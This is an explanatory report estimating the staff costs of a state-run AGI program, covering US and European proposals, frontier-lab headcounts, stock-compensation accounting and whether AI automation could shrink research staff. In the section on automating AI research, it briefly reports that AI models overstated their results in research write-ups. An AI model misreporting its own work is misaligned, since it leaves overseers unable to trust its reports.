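# Personnel costs of a public AGI program at frontier-lab pay

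## What a public AGI program is and how its wage bill is counted

A public AGI program is a state-funded and state-directed effort to build frontier AI systems up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the United States, private companies now do this work. Those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs, and their staff earn on average more than a million dollars a year, mostly in company stock. A government that wanted to build AGI itself would have to hire from the same labor market and buy compute (the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models). The cost of the staff is a separate question from whether public pay law would let a government hire them.

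### Proposals for a public program

The idea entered official debate in Washington in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on economic and security relations with China. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. It recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommends that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that moves defense orders to the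 front of a supplier's queue.

Both measures deal with companies and goods. The recommendation does not specify a staff number, a pay level or an employer for the researchers, although its emphasis on contracts suggests that most of them would stay on company payrolls. A DX rating can speed up a delivery of chips or transformers, but it gives the government no claim on researchers. A year later, the *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened instead with a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions.

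The Commission did not specify the size of the program, so others have tried to estimate it. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) took the phrase to mean a project that the US government starts, that pools private AI resources such as compute, and that spends on compute about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program spent at its peak. That share was 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year today, and 0.8% for Apollo, or about $244 billion. They calculated that such a project could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. Their estimate covers chips and electricity but not staff.

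Chessen and Martell (2025) argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a secret, military effort would erode public trust and provoke a race with China that the United States might lose. They preferred a civilian, open program modeled on Apollo, which would focus as much on spreading AI through the economy as on inventing it. Their version includes AI education, a national data infrastructure, new power plants and local offices that help small businesses adopt the technology. This breadth would affect the wage bill, because the program would employ many people who never train a model, and few of them would need frontier-lab pay.

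European proposals usually take their name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member governments fund jointly. *CERN for AI*, a plan from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), calls for €35 billion over three years to secure competitive compute. It also proposes a single "talent hub" for the researchers and one to five separate compute hubs. Its stated aims are frontier models and trustworthy AI, not AGI by name, but the institution would do much the same work as a public AGI program. At roughly €12 billion a year, it would have about a tenth of the compute money in Berg and Ho's Manhattan-sized case, so the same research staff would take up a larger share of its budget.

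### The Genesis Mission and US policy in late 2026

The Genesis Mission, a large US government AI effort that officials compare to the Manhattan Project, is not an AGI program. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a platform that joins federal scientific datasets, supercomputers and automated laboratories, on which the Energy Department and its partners would train "scientific foundation models" and build AI agents to test hypotheses. The fields it lists include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, and semiconductors, and it does not mention AGI.

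Genesis is also staffed differently. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the mission will draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff and mobilize the department's 17 national laboratories. These people already have jobs, most of them in fields other than AI, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers an AGI program would need to recruit. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications, as Stan reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). That averages about $18 million a project, which is the spending pattern of a large research grant program rather than a frontier lab.

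The Manhattan Project comparison has spread well beyond Genesis. Gibbons (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026) found nuclear analogies throughout government rhetoric about AI and noted that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Actual policy has instead favored cooperation with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump said that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The vice president presented the accord as a preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Six frontier developers are taking part, and the government may let the industry set up its own standards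 body (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force now coordinates the policy. It has four leaders and no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its work runs for 120 days, into early 2027, and its recommendations are still undecided. According to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), the administration relies on voluntary model reviews and corporate self-policing, and some officials are wary of anything that might slow the companies down. One co-chair, Scott Kupor, also runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, but nothing in the task force's reported mandate concerns hiring researchers to build AGI.

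Public ownership is nonetheless under discussion. In June 2026 Trump was exploring government stakes in American AI companies, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026). The same month the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued against government control or ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). A minority stake alone would not create a public AGI program, because the state would own part of a lab without directing its work.

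### The forms a program could take

A government that did decide to build AGI would have five main ways to organize the work:

- A government agency would hire the researchers directly, as public employees.
- A contractor-operated laboratory would belong to the government, while a university or company employed its staff under contract, as at most of the Energy Department's national laboratories.
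- A state-owned company would employ the staff itself, with the government as its controlling shareholder.
- A contract with an existing lab would leave the researchers with their present employer, and the government would pay for the work and set its goals.
- A takeover would make the government the owner of an existing lab, including its staff, its compute and its debts.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, possibly through the Defense Production Act. Under that law, the executive can compel companies to accept contracts that the national defense requires and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used these powers to claim most of the available compute, no one outside its project could train a frontier model. This might resemble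 nationalization, even though ownership would not formally change. Hastings-Woodhouse added that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

The program's legal form affects the wage bill because it determines who employs the researchers, which pay rules apply to them, and whether they can hold stock. A government agency has no shares to give, but a lab under contract could still grant its own, and it would recover its staff costs through the price it charges the government. If the government took over a lab, the researchers would already hold some stock and have been promised more, and the government would have to decide what to do about both.

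### How the wage bill adds up

Whatever the form, the yearly cost of the staff follows from one identity:

annual wage bill = headcount × average personnel cost + the extra cost of a few very large packages + whatever replaces equity

Headcount is the average number of people on the payroll during the year. Personnel cost is everything an employer spends on staff: salary, bonus, benefits, payroll tax and stock. The very large packages are mainly nine-figure offers, meaning $100 million or more to one person. They are usually spread over several years, so an annual bill should include only one year's share of each. Equity is ownership in the company. A state cannot offer equity, and the last term covers whatever it would pay to make up for that.

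Stock needs its own term in the wage bill, as a hypothetical employee shows. Ana joins a lab on a salary of $300,000 a year, and her benefits and payroll tax cost the lab another $60,000. The lab also promises her 4,000 shares, priced at $200 each that day, so the award has a grant-date value of $800,000. The shares vest, or become hers, at a rate of 1,000 a year for four years, and if she leaves early she loses any shares that have not vested. The lab records the award in its accounts as stock-based compensation, an expense of $200,000 a year. Ana's personnel cost is therefore $560,000 a year.

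Two years later the share price has tripled to $600. Ana's next 1,000 shares will be worth $600,000 if the price holds, but the lab still records an expense of $200,000 because it uses the grant-date value. If she left now, she would give up 2,000 shares worth $1.2 million. A public program that offered her $560,000 a year would match the expense the lab records for her, but she would earn $400,000 a year less than if she stayed. To match her current pay, the program would need to spend $960,000 in each of the next two years, and the extra $400,000 a year belongs in the last term of the identity. If the share price had instead fallen to $50, the $560,000 offer would exceed her current pay by $150,000 a year.

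The example also shows how easily the same money can be counted twice. An average from a lab's accounts normally includes stock at its recorded value and may also include some of the very large packages, so the last two terms should include only what the average leaves out. If the average covers only cash pay, the full amount replacing stock goes in the last term.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a program employs 1,000 people at Ana's average of $560,000, for a base of $560 million a year. If one of them is a star researcher with a package of $200 million over four years, that person receives $50 million a year. This is about $49 million more than the average already covers, so one hire raises the bill by almost 9%. If 200 others were in Ana's position after the share price tripled, replacing their lost gains would add another $80 million. The total would be about $689 million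 a year, so a headcount and an average are not enough to estimate the bill.

### Two claims about the bill

People who discuss public AGI programs make two claims about staff that seem to conflict. They say that personnel cost is negligible next to the cost of compute, and that public pay scales are a binding constraint, meaning the limit that determines what the program can achieve, so that relaxing other limits changes little.

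Whether a public AGI program's wage bill is a rounding error depends on the size of its compute budget as much as on pay. One percent of Berg and Ho's $122 billion would pay about 1,200 people a million dollars each. The same wage bill would take up nearly a tenth of a budget on the European scale.

The binding-constraint claim concerns what happens when a program has too few researchers, which cannot be determined from their share of the budget. If a program has enough compute to run 100 large experiments a month but only enough researchers to design and interpret 40, doubling the compute would still produce 40 useful experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, the program can buy more compute and manage with a smaller staff, but if it is low, a shortage of researchers holds the program back however much compute it has, even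 when hiring them would have cost very little by comparison. Berg and Ho give one reason to take the shortage seriously: the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer, and far more human effort, than expected. That is a single case, and it concerns the labor of scaling up a model rather than research in general.

A pay cap, which is a legal limit on what a public body may pay an employee or reimburse a contractor for an employee's pay, further complicates the comparison. If the cap keeps researchers away, it also shrinks the wage bill, so a low staff cost could mean either that the program hired researchers at low pay or that it failed to hire them.

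The pay scales would constrain the program only if the cap applied to the legal form the government chose, enough of the researchers it needed refused the lower pay, and neither more compute nor AI systems could do those researchers' work. The last condition is far from certain. Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government project already includes a plan for automated research, with limits that its board would approve.

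## How many people the program would employ

Plans for a public AGI program seldom include a staff number. Neither the Commission nor Berg and Ho gave one, and the Genesis Mission's 40,000 people are existing staff. CFG assumed 3,000 staff for its "CERN for AI", roughly ten times the few hundred researchers that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to gather at a secure site. The largest independent labs now employ more than either figure, partly because their totals include everyone who sells and supports a commercial product.

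### Plans that give a figure

CFG's number comes from a footnote to its cost estimate. CFG assumed 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year, which over three years comes to €4.5 billion, or 14% of a total of €31.5 billion. Most of the rest is hardware. CFG budgeted €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" at about €65,000 each, €5 billion for the equipment that connects them, and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and on-site power. Energy accounts for another €1.5 billion and other operations for €1 billion. (CFG's own assumptions about electricity use and price work out to nearer €0.9 billion, but correcting this would raise the staff share by less than half a percentage point.)

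The footnote gives a unit price or a markup for each piece of hardware, but it does not show how CFG reached the figure of 3,000 staff or break it down by type of job. It also puts data center maintenance and "governance overhead" under other operations, so some of the people who keep the buildings running or serve the governing bodies may not be among the 3,000. The staff line equals exactly three full years of pay for 3,000 people, so CFG assumed a fully staffed lab from the first day.

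The staff would be this large partly because CFG wanted Europe to pursue several routes to trustworthy AI in parallel, through 3 to 10 work programmes, rather than copy the American labs. If 3,000 people were divided evenly, each programme would have between 300 and 1,000, so a single programme could be as large as a small AI company.

*Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), kept the earlier estimate of €30–35 billion and worked out the organization in more detail. It proposed in-house teams alongside program directors modeled on those at ARPA, the US defense research agency whose managers fund outside groups. The program would pay for university researchers funded through these directors, but the lab's headcount would not include them. The headcount would therefore understate the number of people the program pays for, by a larger margin as the lab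 places more work outside.

Aschenbrenner gave his figure in passing in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that a government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, that the leading labs would merge into it more or less voluntarily, and that the "core AGI research team" of a few hundred people would move to a secure location. He did not expect most of them to become government employees. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government.

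His few hundred are therefore only the researchers at the center of a much larger project, which includes a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Most of the people who build, run and guard the cluster would presumably work for the companies in the joint venture. His figure is a useful guess at how few researchers could do the central work, but it doesn't cover a whole institution, so it can't be compared directly with CFG's 3,000.

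### What the labs employ

The labs themselves offer a better check, since they have had to hire for the work.

| Lab | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Fortune |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (planned) | about 8,000 | Fortune |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
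| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | about 5,300 | EconoTimes |

The early figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, which also lists 275 people at Cohere, a smaller developer of language models. OpenAI had 375 employees in total in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, so a few hundred people could evidently produce the best model in the world at that time. That may not be enough now, when the labs train on far larger clusters and test their models much more extensively. OpenAI has since grown twelvefold, but it has also built one of the most widely used consumer products in the world, and the totals don't show how much of the growth went into research.

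The recent Anthropic figures come from the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). They are firmer than the OpenAI figures, which Fortune (2026) took from a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people. Anthropic's quarterly staff cost and monthly cost per employee, both from Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026), also imply about 5,300 employees, which is the number at the end of the quarter. The wage bill depends on the average over the quarter, which was probably a few hundred lower because the company is growing so fast.

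Anthropic added about 4,360 people in 21 months, or a little over 200 a month. OpenAI's plan for 2026 would add almost 400 a month. A public program that started with no staff and added 200 people a month would take 15 months to reach CFG's 3,000 and would average about 2,400 over its first three years. At the pay CFG assumes, that would cut the staff cost from €4.5 billion to about €3.6 billion. Even 200 a month may be optimistic for a new institution, because Anthropic was already well known to researchers when it began growing quickly and could pay them in stock.

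### Jobs a state could drop and jobs it would add

None of these totals separates researchers from salespeople. According to Fortune, OpenAI's new hires would work largely in product development, engineering, research and sales, which covers most of what such a company does. Anthropic's customer count gives some idea of its commercial workload. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each brought in $100,000 or more over the previous year, and about 250 of them more than $10 million.

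A public AGI program would have few large customers. If Anthropic had one sales or support employee for every ten of its large customers, which is an invented ratio, about 1,200 people, or more than a fifth of the company, would be in jobs that a state lab could mostly do without. A state lab could also drop much of the work on billing, advertising and consumer apps.

How much it could drop depends on what the government wants from the program. CFG wanted private companies to build applications on the lab's models, under license or through remote access, and Petropoulos and colleagues included licensing revenue and rent from spare computing capacity among the funding sources. Both plans would require some commercial staff. The civilian program that Chessen and Martell prefer could employ more people in outreach than in research. A secret military project would need almost no commercial or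 outreach staff but would spend far more effort on security.

Even the European plan requires considerable security work. CFG used a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, in which level 1 should stop amateurs and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies. CFG wanted level 3, enough to deal with crime syndicates and insiders, as an immediate priority for the lab's most sensitive models. Level 3 involves central control over where model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are stored, full-time security at the data centers, inspections for intruders, and rules on which employees may have access. For staff who handle sensitive information about AI risks, CFG proposed level 4 personnel measures, such as occasional integrity tests and an advanced program to detect insider threats. It also proposed a separate unit to assess risks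 from AI models and report them to governments.

Aschenbrenner expected much harsher conditions, including "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and work inside a SCIF, a room or building designed to prevent eavesdropping on classified work. The government would also protect the data centers. All of these measures would require staff, but neither plan includes an estimate of how many.

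Staffing a guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave. CFG's plan has one site for researchers and up to five for computing. If each of the six sites had ten posts (another invented number), the lab would need roughly 300 guards, equal to a tenth of its staff. It would also need investigators, cybersecurity specialists and people to run clearances. Most security staff would earn ordinary public-sector pay, so a larger security force would raise the headcount much more than the wage bill and lower the average cost per person.

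Subtracting 1,200 commercial jobs from Anthropic's 5,300 employees and adding 300 guards gives about 4,400. The exact number means little because it depends on two invented ratios, but the calculation suggests that a state version of a frontier lab would be only somewhat smaller than the original.

### Three program sizes

Estimates of the wage bill need fixed numbers to work with, and three sizes cover the plausible range:

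- **A core team of 500.** This would hold Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers and the engineers who work most closely with them. It lies between OpenAI's total staff in early 2023 and its staff at the end of that year. A team this small works only if companies or other agencies run the data centers, provide the security and handle the administration.
- **A lab of 3,000 to 5,000.** CFG's estimate forms the lower end, and the upper end is close to Anthropic in September 2026. A lab of this size could train its own frontier models without relying on another lab's staff.
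- **A merger of 15,000 or more.** OpenAI's planned 8,000 and Anthropic's 5,300 already make 13,300, so a third lab would need only 1,700 people to bring the total to 15,000. The government would take on the sales and product staff along with the researchers, at least until it sold or closed the commercial business.

The middle size is the most realistic for a program that has to stand on its own. The core team looks much cheaper, but partly because it leaves out people whom the government would still pay through contracts. The merger's size reflects how many people the labs employ at the time of the takeover, including thousands whom no one would hire for an AGI program started from nothing.

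### Whether AI would shrink the staff

All three sizes are based on how labs worked up to 2026. AI now does a growing share of that work, so a program that began hiring in 2027 might need fewer people. Coding has changed the most. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems and increasingly use them to write tests and check code (*Automating AI Research*, 2026).

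Faster coding reduces the staff only as far as coding was what took up their time. Readers discussed this limit under a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, about how much faster AI makes Anthropic's researchers. Let *c* be the share of working time that used to go into coding, and let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds coding up. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, the share of the original staff needed for the same output is:

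(1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*

If coding takes up half of staff time and AI makes it ten times faster, the lab needs 55% of its former staff to do the same work. Even if coding took no time, the lab would still need 50%. If coding takes up only 30% of staff time, a tenfold speed-up leaves 73%. These figures assume that coding and other work are needed in fixed proportions, so more of one cannot make up for less of the other (an elasticity of substitution of zero). If researchers can replace some of their thinking with large numbers of cheap experiments, the staff could shrink further. One commenter's experience with product development suggests that this is hard. The commenter's team could test more ideas than before, but it found good ones about as often.

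So far the labs have not used AI to employ fewer people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and as an admission that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. Yet Anthropic increased its staff more than fivefold in under two years, even though it had some of the best AI in the world. Some of the growth served its customers. AI may also make each researcher more valuable, which is a reason to hire more of them.

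In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). If a program worked the same way in 2027, the remaining 12% would be a rough limit on how much engineering work it could save. A team of 1,000 engineers would shrink by 120 if those changes took as much effort as the others, but the changes AI can make alone are probably easier. The figure is a weaker guide to 2028. If the share of changes AI makes alone doubled every year, it would reach 48% in October 2028, and people would still be involved in about half of all changes.

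The finding may also soon be out of date. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since a person who steers ten AI agents still counts as involved. In that case the engineers keep their jobs and get more done.

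**METR's assessment of Anthropic.** In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and to its reliance on people's judgments of how much AI helps them, which are difficult to make. A government should be equally careful about basing its headcount on researchers' estimates of their own productivity.

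In November METR published a stronger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR made the estimate.

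METR measured how fast the models improve, and Anthropic's staff grew several times over between 2024 and 2026, so the measurement doesn't show that half the researchers could now do the same work. A program that only had to keep the pace of 2024 and 2025 might manage with fewer people in 2027. But to reach AGI first, it would have to match the current pace, and its competitors have the same tools and a full staff. It would also need access to AI as good as theirs. A merged lab would have this from the start, while a new agency would have to license the models or build them first.

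Anthropic expects the effect to grow. Rijo reported that on November 2 the company said in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. In another amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This makes a reduction in 2028 more plausible, but it is not yet evidence of one.

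In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

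Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post, attributes the failure to a lack of creativity and judgment. It adds that limits on compute or the need for data from real-world experiments could still slow progress after agents overcome these weaknesses.

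These results are a reason not to cut the core team in 2027. Its members choose which questions to pursue and decide whether an answer is right, and the agents did badly at both. If models continue to overstate their results, a lab that runs more automated experiments may even need additional experienced people to check them. Staffing needs for 2028 are much less certain, because later models may have the judgment that the 2026 models lack.

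A program could decide which posts to fill based on their tasks, instead of cutting every type of post by the same percentage. Epoch AI has divided the research work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The program would leave posts unfilled if they consist mainly of highly rated tasks.

This evidence supports keeping all three sizes as they are for 2027. For 2028, a lower case for the middle size could start from a lab of 4,000 people, with 3,000 researchers and engineers and 1,000 staff in security, operations and administration. If AI cut the technical staff to 55% of its original size, as in the example where coding took up half of their time, 1,650 would remain. The lab would then employ 2,650 people, about a third fewer. The core team of 500 would shrink less, because it contains the people whose work AI does worst.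 A merger's staff would shrink only if the government chose to dismiss people it had just taken on.

If research were fully automated during 2028, the program would mainly need staff to secure the systems, supervise them and check their output. A government couldn't safely plan on that. A program that started in January 2027 and hired 200 people a month would reach 3,000 around the end of March 2028, so it would have to make most of its job offers before it knew whether it needed the people.

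## What an average employee costs at a frontier lab

The average employee cost Anthropic about $1.28 million a year in the third quarter of 2026, and probably cost OpenAI between $1.7 million and $2 million in 2025. Stock makes up most of the cost at both labs.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's figures are the firmest because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added third-quarter results. From these, Kabir reported employee compensation expenses of $1.7 billion, or $106,920 per employee a month. That comes to $1.28 million over twelve months.

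That figure is based on end-of-quarter headcount. If headcount averaged 5,000 over the quarter, the cost per person rises to $1.36 million a year.

Other figures in the amendment give a good idea of how much of the expense was stock. Rijo reported revenue of $16,956 million, an operating loss of $567 million, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. The company also reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The adjusted figure leaves out stock-based compensation and the donation charges, so anyone who knows the other numbers can solve for the stock:

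stock-based compensation ≈ 15% × $16,956 million + $567 million − $2,000 million ≈ $1,110 million

Anthropic rounds the margin to a whole percentage point, so the true amount could be from about $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. The investor research site Sacra notes that the adjusted results exclude all non-cash charitable contributions, so the amount would be a little lower if Anthropic made other non-cash gifts that quarter.

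Stock therefore accounts for roughly 65% of the total, or about $830,000 per employee a year. Salary, bonus, benefits and payroll tax cost the other $450,000. If benefits and payroll tax add a fifth to salary, as in Ana's case, this corresponds to cash pay of about $375,000. That fits the base salaries above $400,000 that Fortune (2026) reported at Anthropic in August.

Kabir's $1.7 billion can't include the donation charges, because they are larger than that. Adding them would raise the cost to about $2.8 million per employee at an annual rate. It is better to leave them out of the average, because the money goes to charities and a government could hire people without copying the program. The case for including them is that the program is a benefit of working at Anthropic, and some employees may value it highly.

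Multiplying one quarter by four is risky, and these quarterly accounts are unaudited. The second quarter provides a partial check. Revenue was $11,555 million, operating profit was $974 million and the adjusted margin was 19%, so stock and donation charges together came to about $1.2 billion. Stock pay in that quarter therefore can't have been much higher than in the third, but it could have been lower.

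### OpenAI's projections

OpenAI has paid its staff even more in stock. A Wall Street Journal analysis put the average at $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total (cited in Fore 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Google, the next closest among large tech startups, paid about $250,000 per employee in today's money before it went public.

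The OpenAI number is less reliable than Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that it comes from financial data OpenAI showed to investors and is a projection for 2025, not a final result. The headcount of 4,000 is also approximate. If it was the number at the end of the year, the average headcount over the year was lower and the average cost per employee was higher.

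In the same analysis, OpenAI's stock-based compensation was 46.2% of revenue, compared with an average of about 6% for 18 tech companies in the year before they listed. This comparison exaggerates how extreme OpenAI's pay is. Anthropic's stock expense was only 6.5% of its third-quarter revenue, close to the tech-company average, yet it spends more than half as much on stock per employee as OpenAI did. Most of the difference between the two labs' percentages comes from revenue, and a public program would have little revenue.

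Cash pay comes on top of the $1.5 million. Fore found that salaries for many OpenAI roles start at over $200,000. A $200,000 salary would cost the company about $240,000 with benefits and payroll tax. If OpenAI instead spends as much cash per employee as Anthropic, the cost is $450,000. The total per employee is therefore between $1.74 million and $1.95 million.

| | Stock | Cash pay, benefits and payroll tax | Total per employee |
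|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | $0.83 million | $0.45 million | $1.28 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.5 million | $0.24–0.45 million (assumed) | $1.74–1.95 million |

The Decoder reported that OpenAI expects compensation costs to rise by $3 billion a year through 2030. If that refers to stock, stock costs would be about $9 billion in 2026. If OpenAI grew steadily that year from 4,000 people to the planned 8,000, it would employ 6,000 on average, and stock would again cost $1.5 million per employee. On this reading, the expected increase comes from having more staff rather than from a higher cost per employee. By 2030 stock costs would reach $21 billion, enough for 14,000 people at the same average.

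### Typical employees, researchers and early joiners

A few very highly paid employees can raise the average far above what the typical employee costs. Suppose that 100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost $10 million a year each (an invented figure). They would account for $1 billion of a $6.8 billion annual bill, and the other 5,200 would average about $1.1 million. The median would probably be lower still.

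Pay also varies by job type. The company-wide averages combine researchers with lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, whose pay is high by ordinary standards but whose skills are easier to find. There is little good evidence on how much more the researchers earn. Fore quoted Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, as saying in 2025 that research scientists at a startup in its fourth major funding round could get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million. Fore also inferred from OpenAI's average that its top people receive even more than $1.5 million. This is surely right, but Tully's range is weak support for it, because a grant of this kind usually vests over four years. It would be worth $500,000 to $1 million a year, which is less than OpenAI's average for all staff.

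There is no published split between technical and other staff, so this estimate assumes that half of Anthropic's employees are researchers and engineers, and that each of them costs three times as much as a colleague in another job. Under these assumptions, technical staff cost $1.92 million each and everyone else costs $640,000. With a ratio of two to one, technical staff would cost $1.7 million each. Changing the ratio has a limited effect because technical staff are half of the employees in the average.

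The year someone joined affects their wealth much more than their recorded cost. In *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, Fore (2026) put employees' combined holdings at $232 billion when Anthropic listed in November 2026, or $44 million per employee. Fore also reported that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) cited model-based estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million.

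These estimates suggest that the holdings are uneven. If all 2,800 still work at Anthropic, they are slightly more than half of its staff, so the median holding is around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Some may have left, which would make the median lower.

A government would be making offers at current market rates, so the cost of recent hires is more useful to it than the wealth of early ones. Anthropic's average is a fairly good guide to that cost because more than 80% of its current staff joined after the end of 2024, and their pay reflects the market of 2025 and 2026.

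### Why recorded cost differs from what employees receive

As in Ana's case, the recorded expense stays the same when the share price rises. (Awards that the employer settles in cash are an exception, because it has to revalue them as the price moves.)

Anthropic's stock options show how wide the gap can become. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth using only if the share's market price is higher. According to Cameron, employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. At the listing price of $83, the options gave holders an average gain of $80.09 each, or about $144 billion in total.

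The accounts would have recorded only a small fraction of this. Companies normally set an option's exercise price at the share's value on the grant date, and an option can't be worth more than the share itself. If Anthropic did this and didn't later change the terms, the total expense for these options over the full vesting period could not exceed 1.8 billion × $2.91, or about $5.2 billion. The employees' gain at the listing price was at least 27 times as large.

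The other awards were worth about $91 billion at $83 a share, if each represents one full share. Adding the options brings the total to $235 billion, close to the $232 billion that Fore reported. The estimate of $44 million per employee therefore seems to be based on outstanding options and awards, some of them unvested, and to exclude shares that employees already owned.

Private companies often promise shares that vest only if the employee stays long enough and the company goes public or is sold. Under US accounting rules, the company records no expense for such an award until the listing or sale. Then, in a single quarter, it records the expense for all the time the employee has already worked.

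A lab with many awards of this kind reports low staff costs before it lists and very high ones in the quarter when it does. If some of Anthropic's 1.1 billion other awards carry this condition, the third-quarter average of $1.28 million is too low. The fourth-quarter accounts would then include several years of expense, and multiplying them by four would greatly overstate the annual cost. A government that wants to know what the staff cost should wait for the first full year after the listing.

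Suppose Ben joined Anthropic in March 2025 with a $1 million stock grant that vests in equal monthly parts over four years. Anthropic announced a funding round that month at a valuation of $61.5 billion, so his grant was worth about 16 millionths of the company. Anthropic records a $250,000 expense for it each year.

The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. Ben's grant did not grow by the same factor because of dilution: the company issued new shares to investors and employees in the meantime, so each old share became a smaller part of the whole. If dilution reduced his part by a quarter, which is an assumption, he had about 12 millionths of the company at the listing:

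$1 million × ($1.5 trillion ÷ $61.5 billion) × 0.75 ≈ $18.3 million

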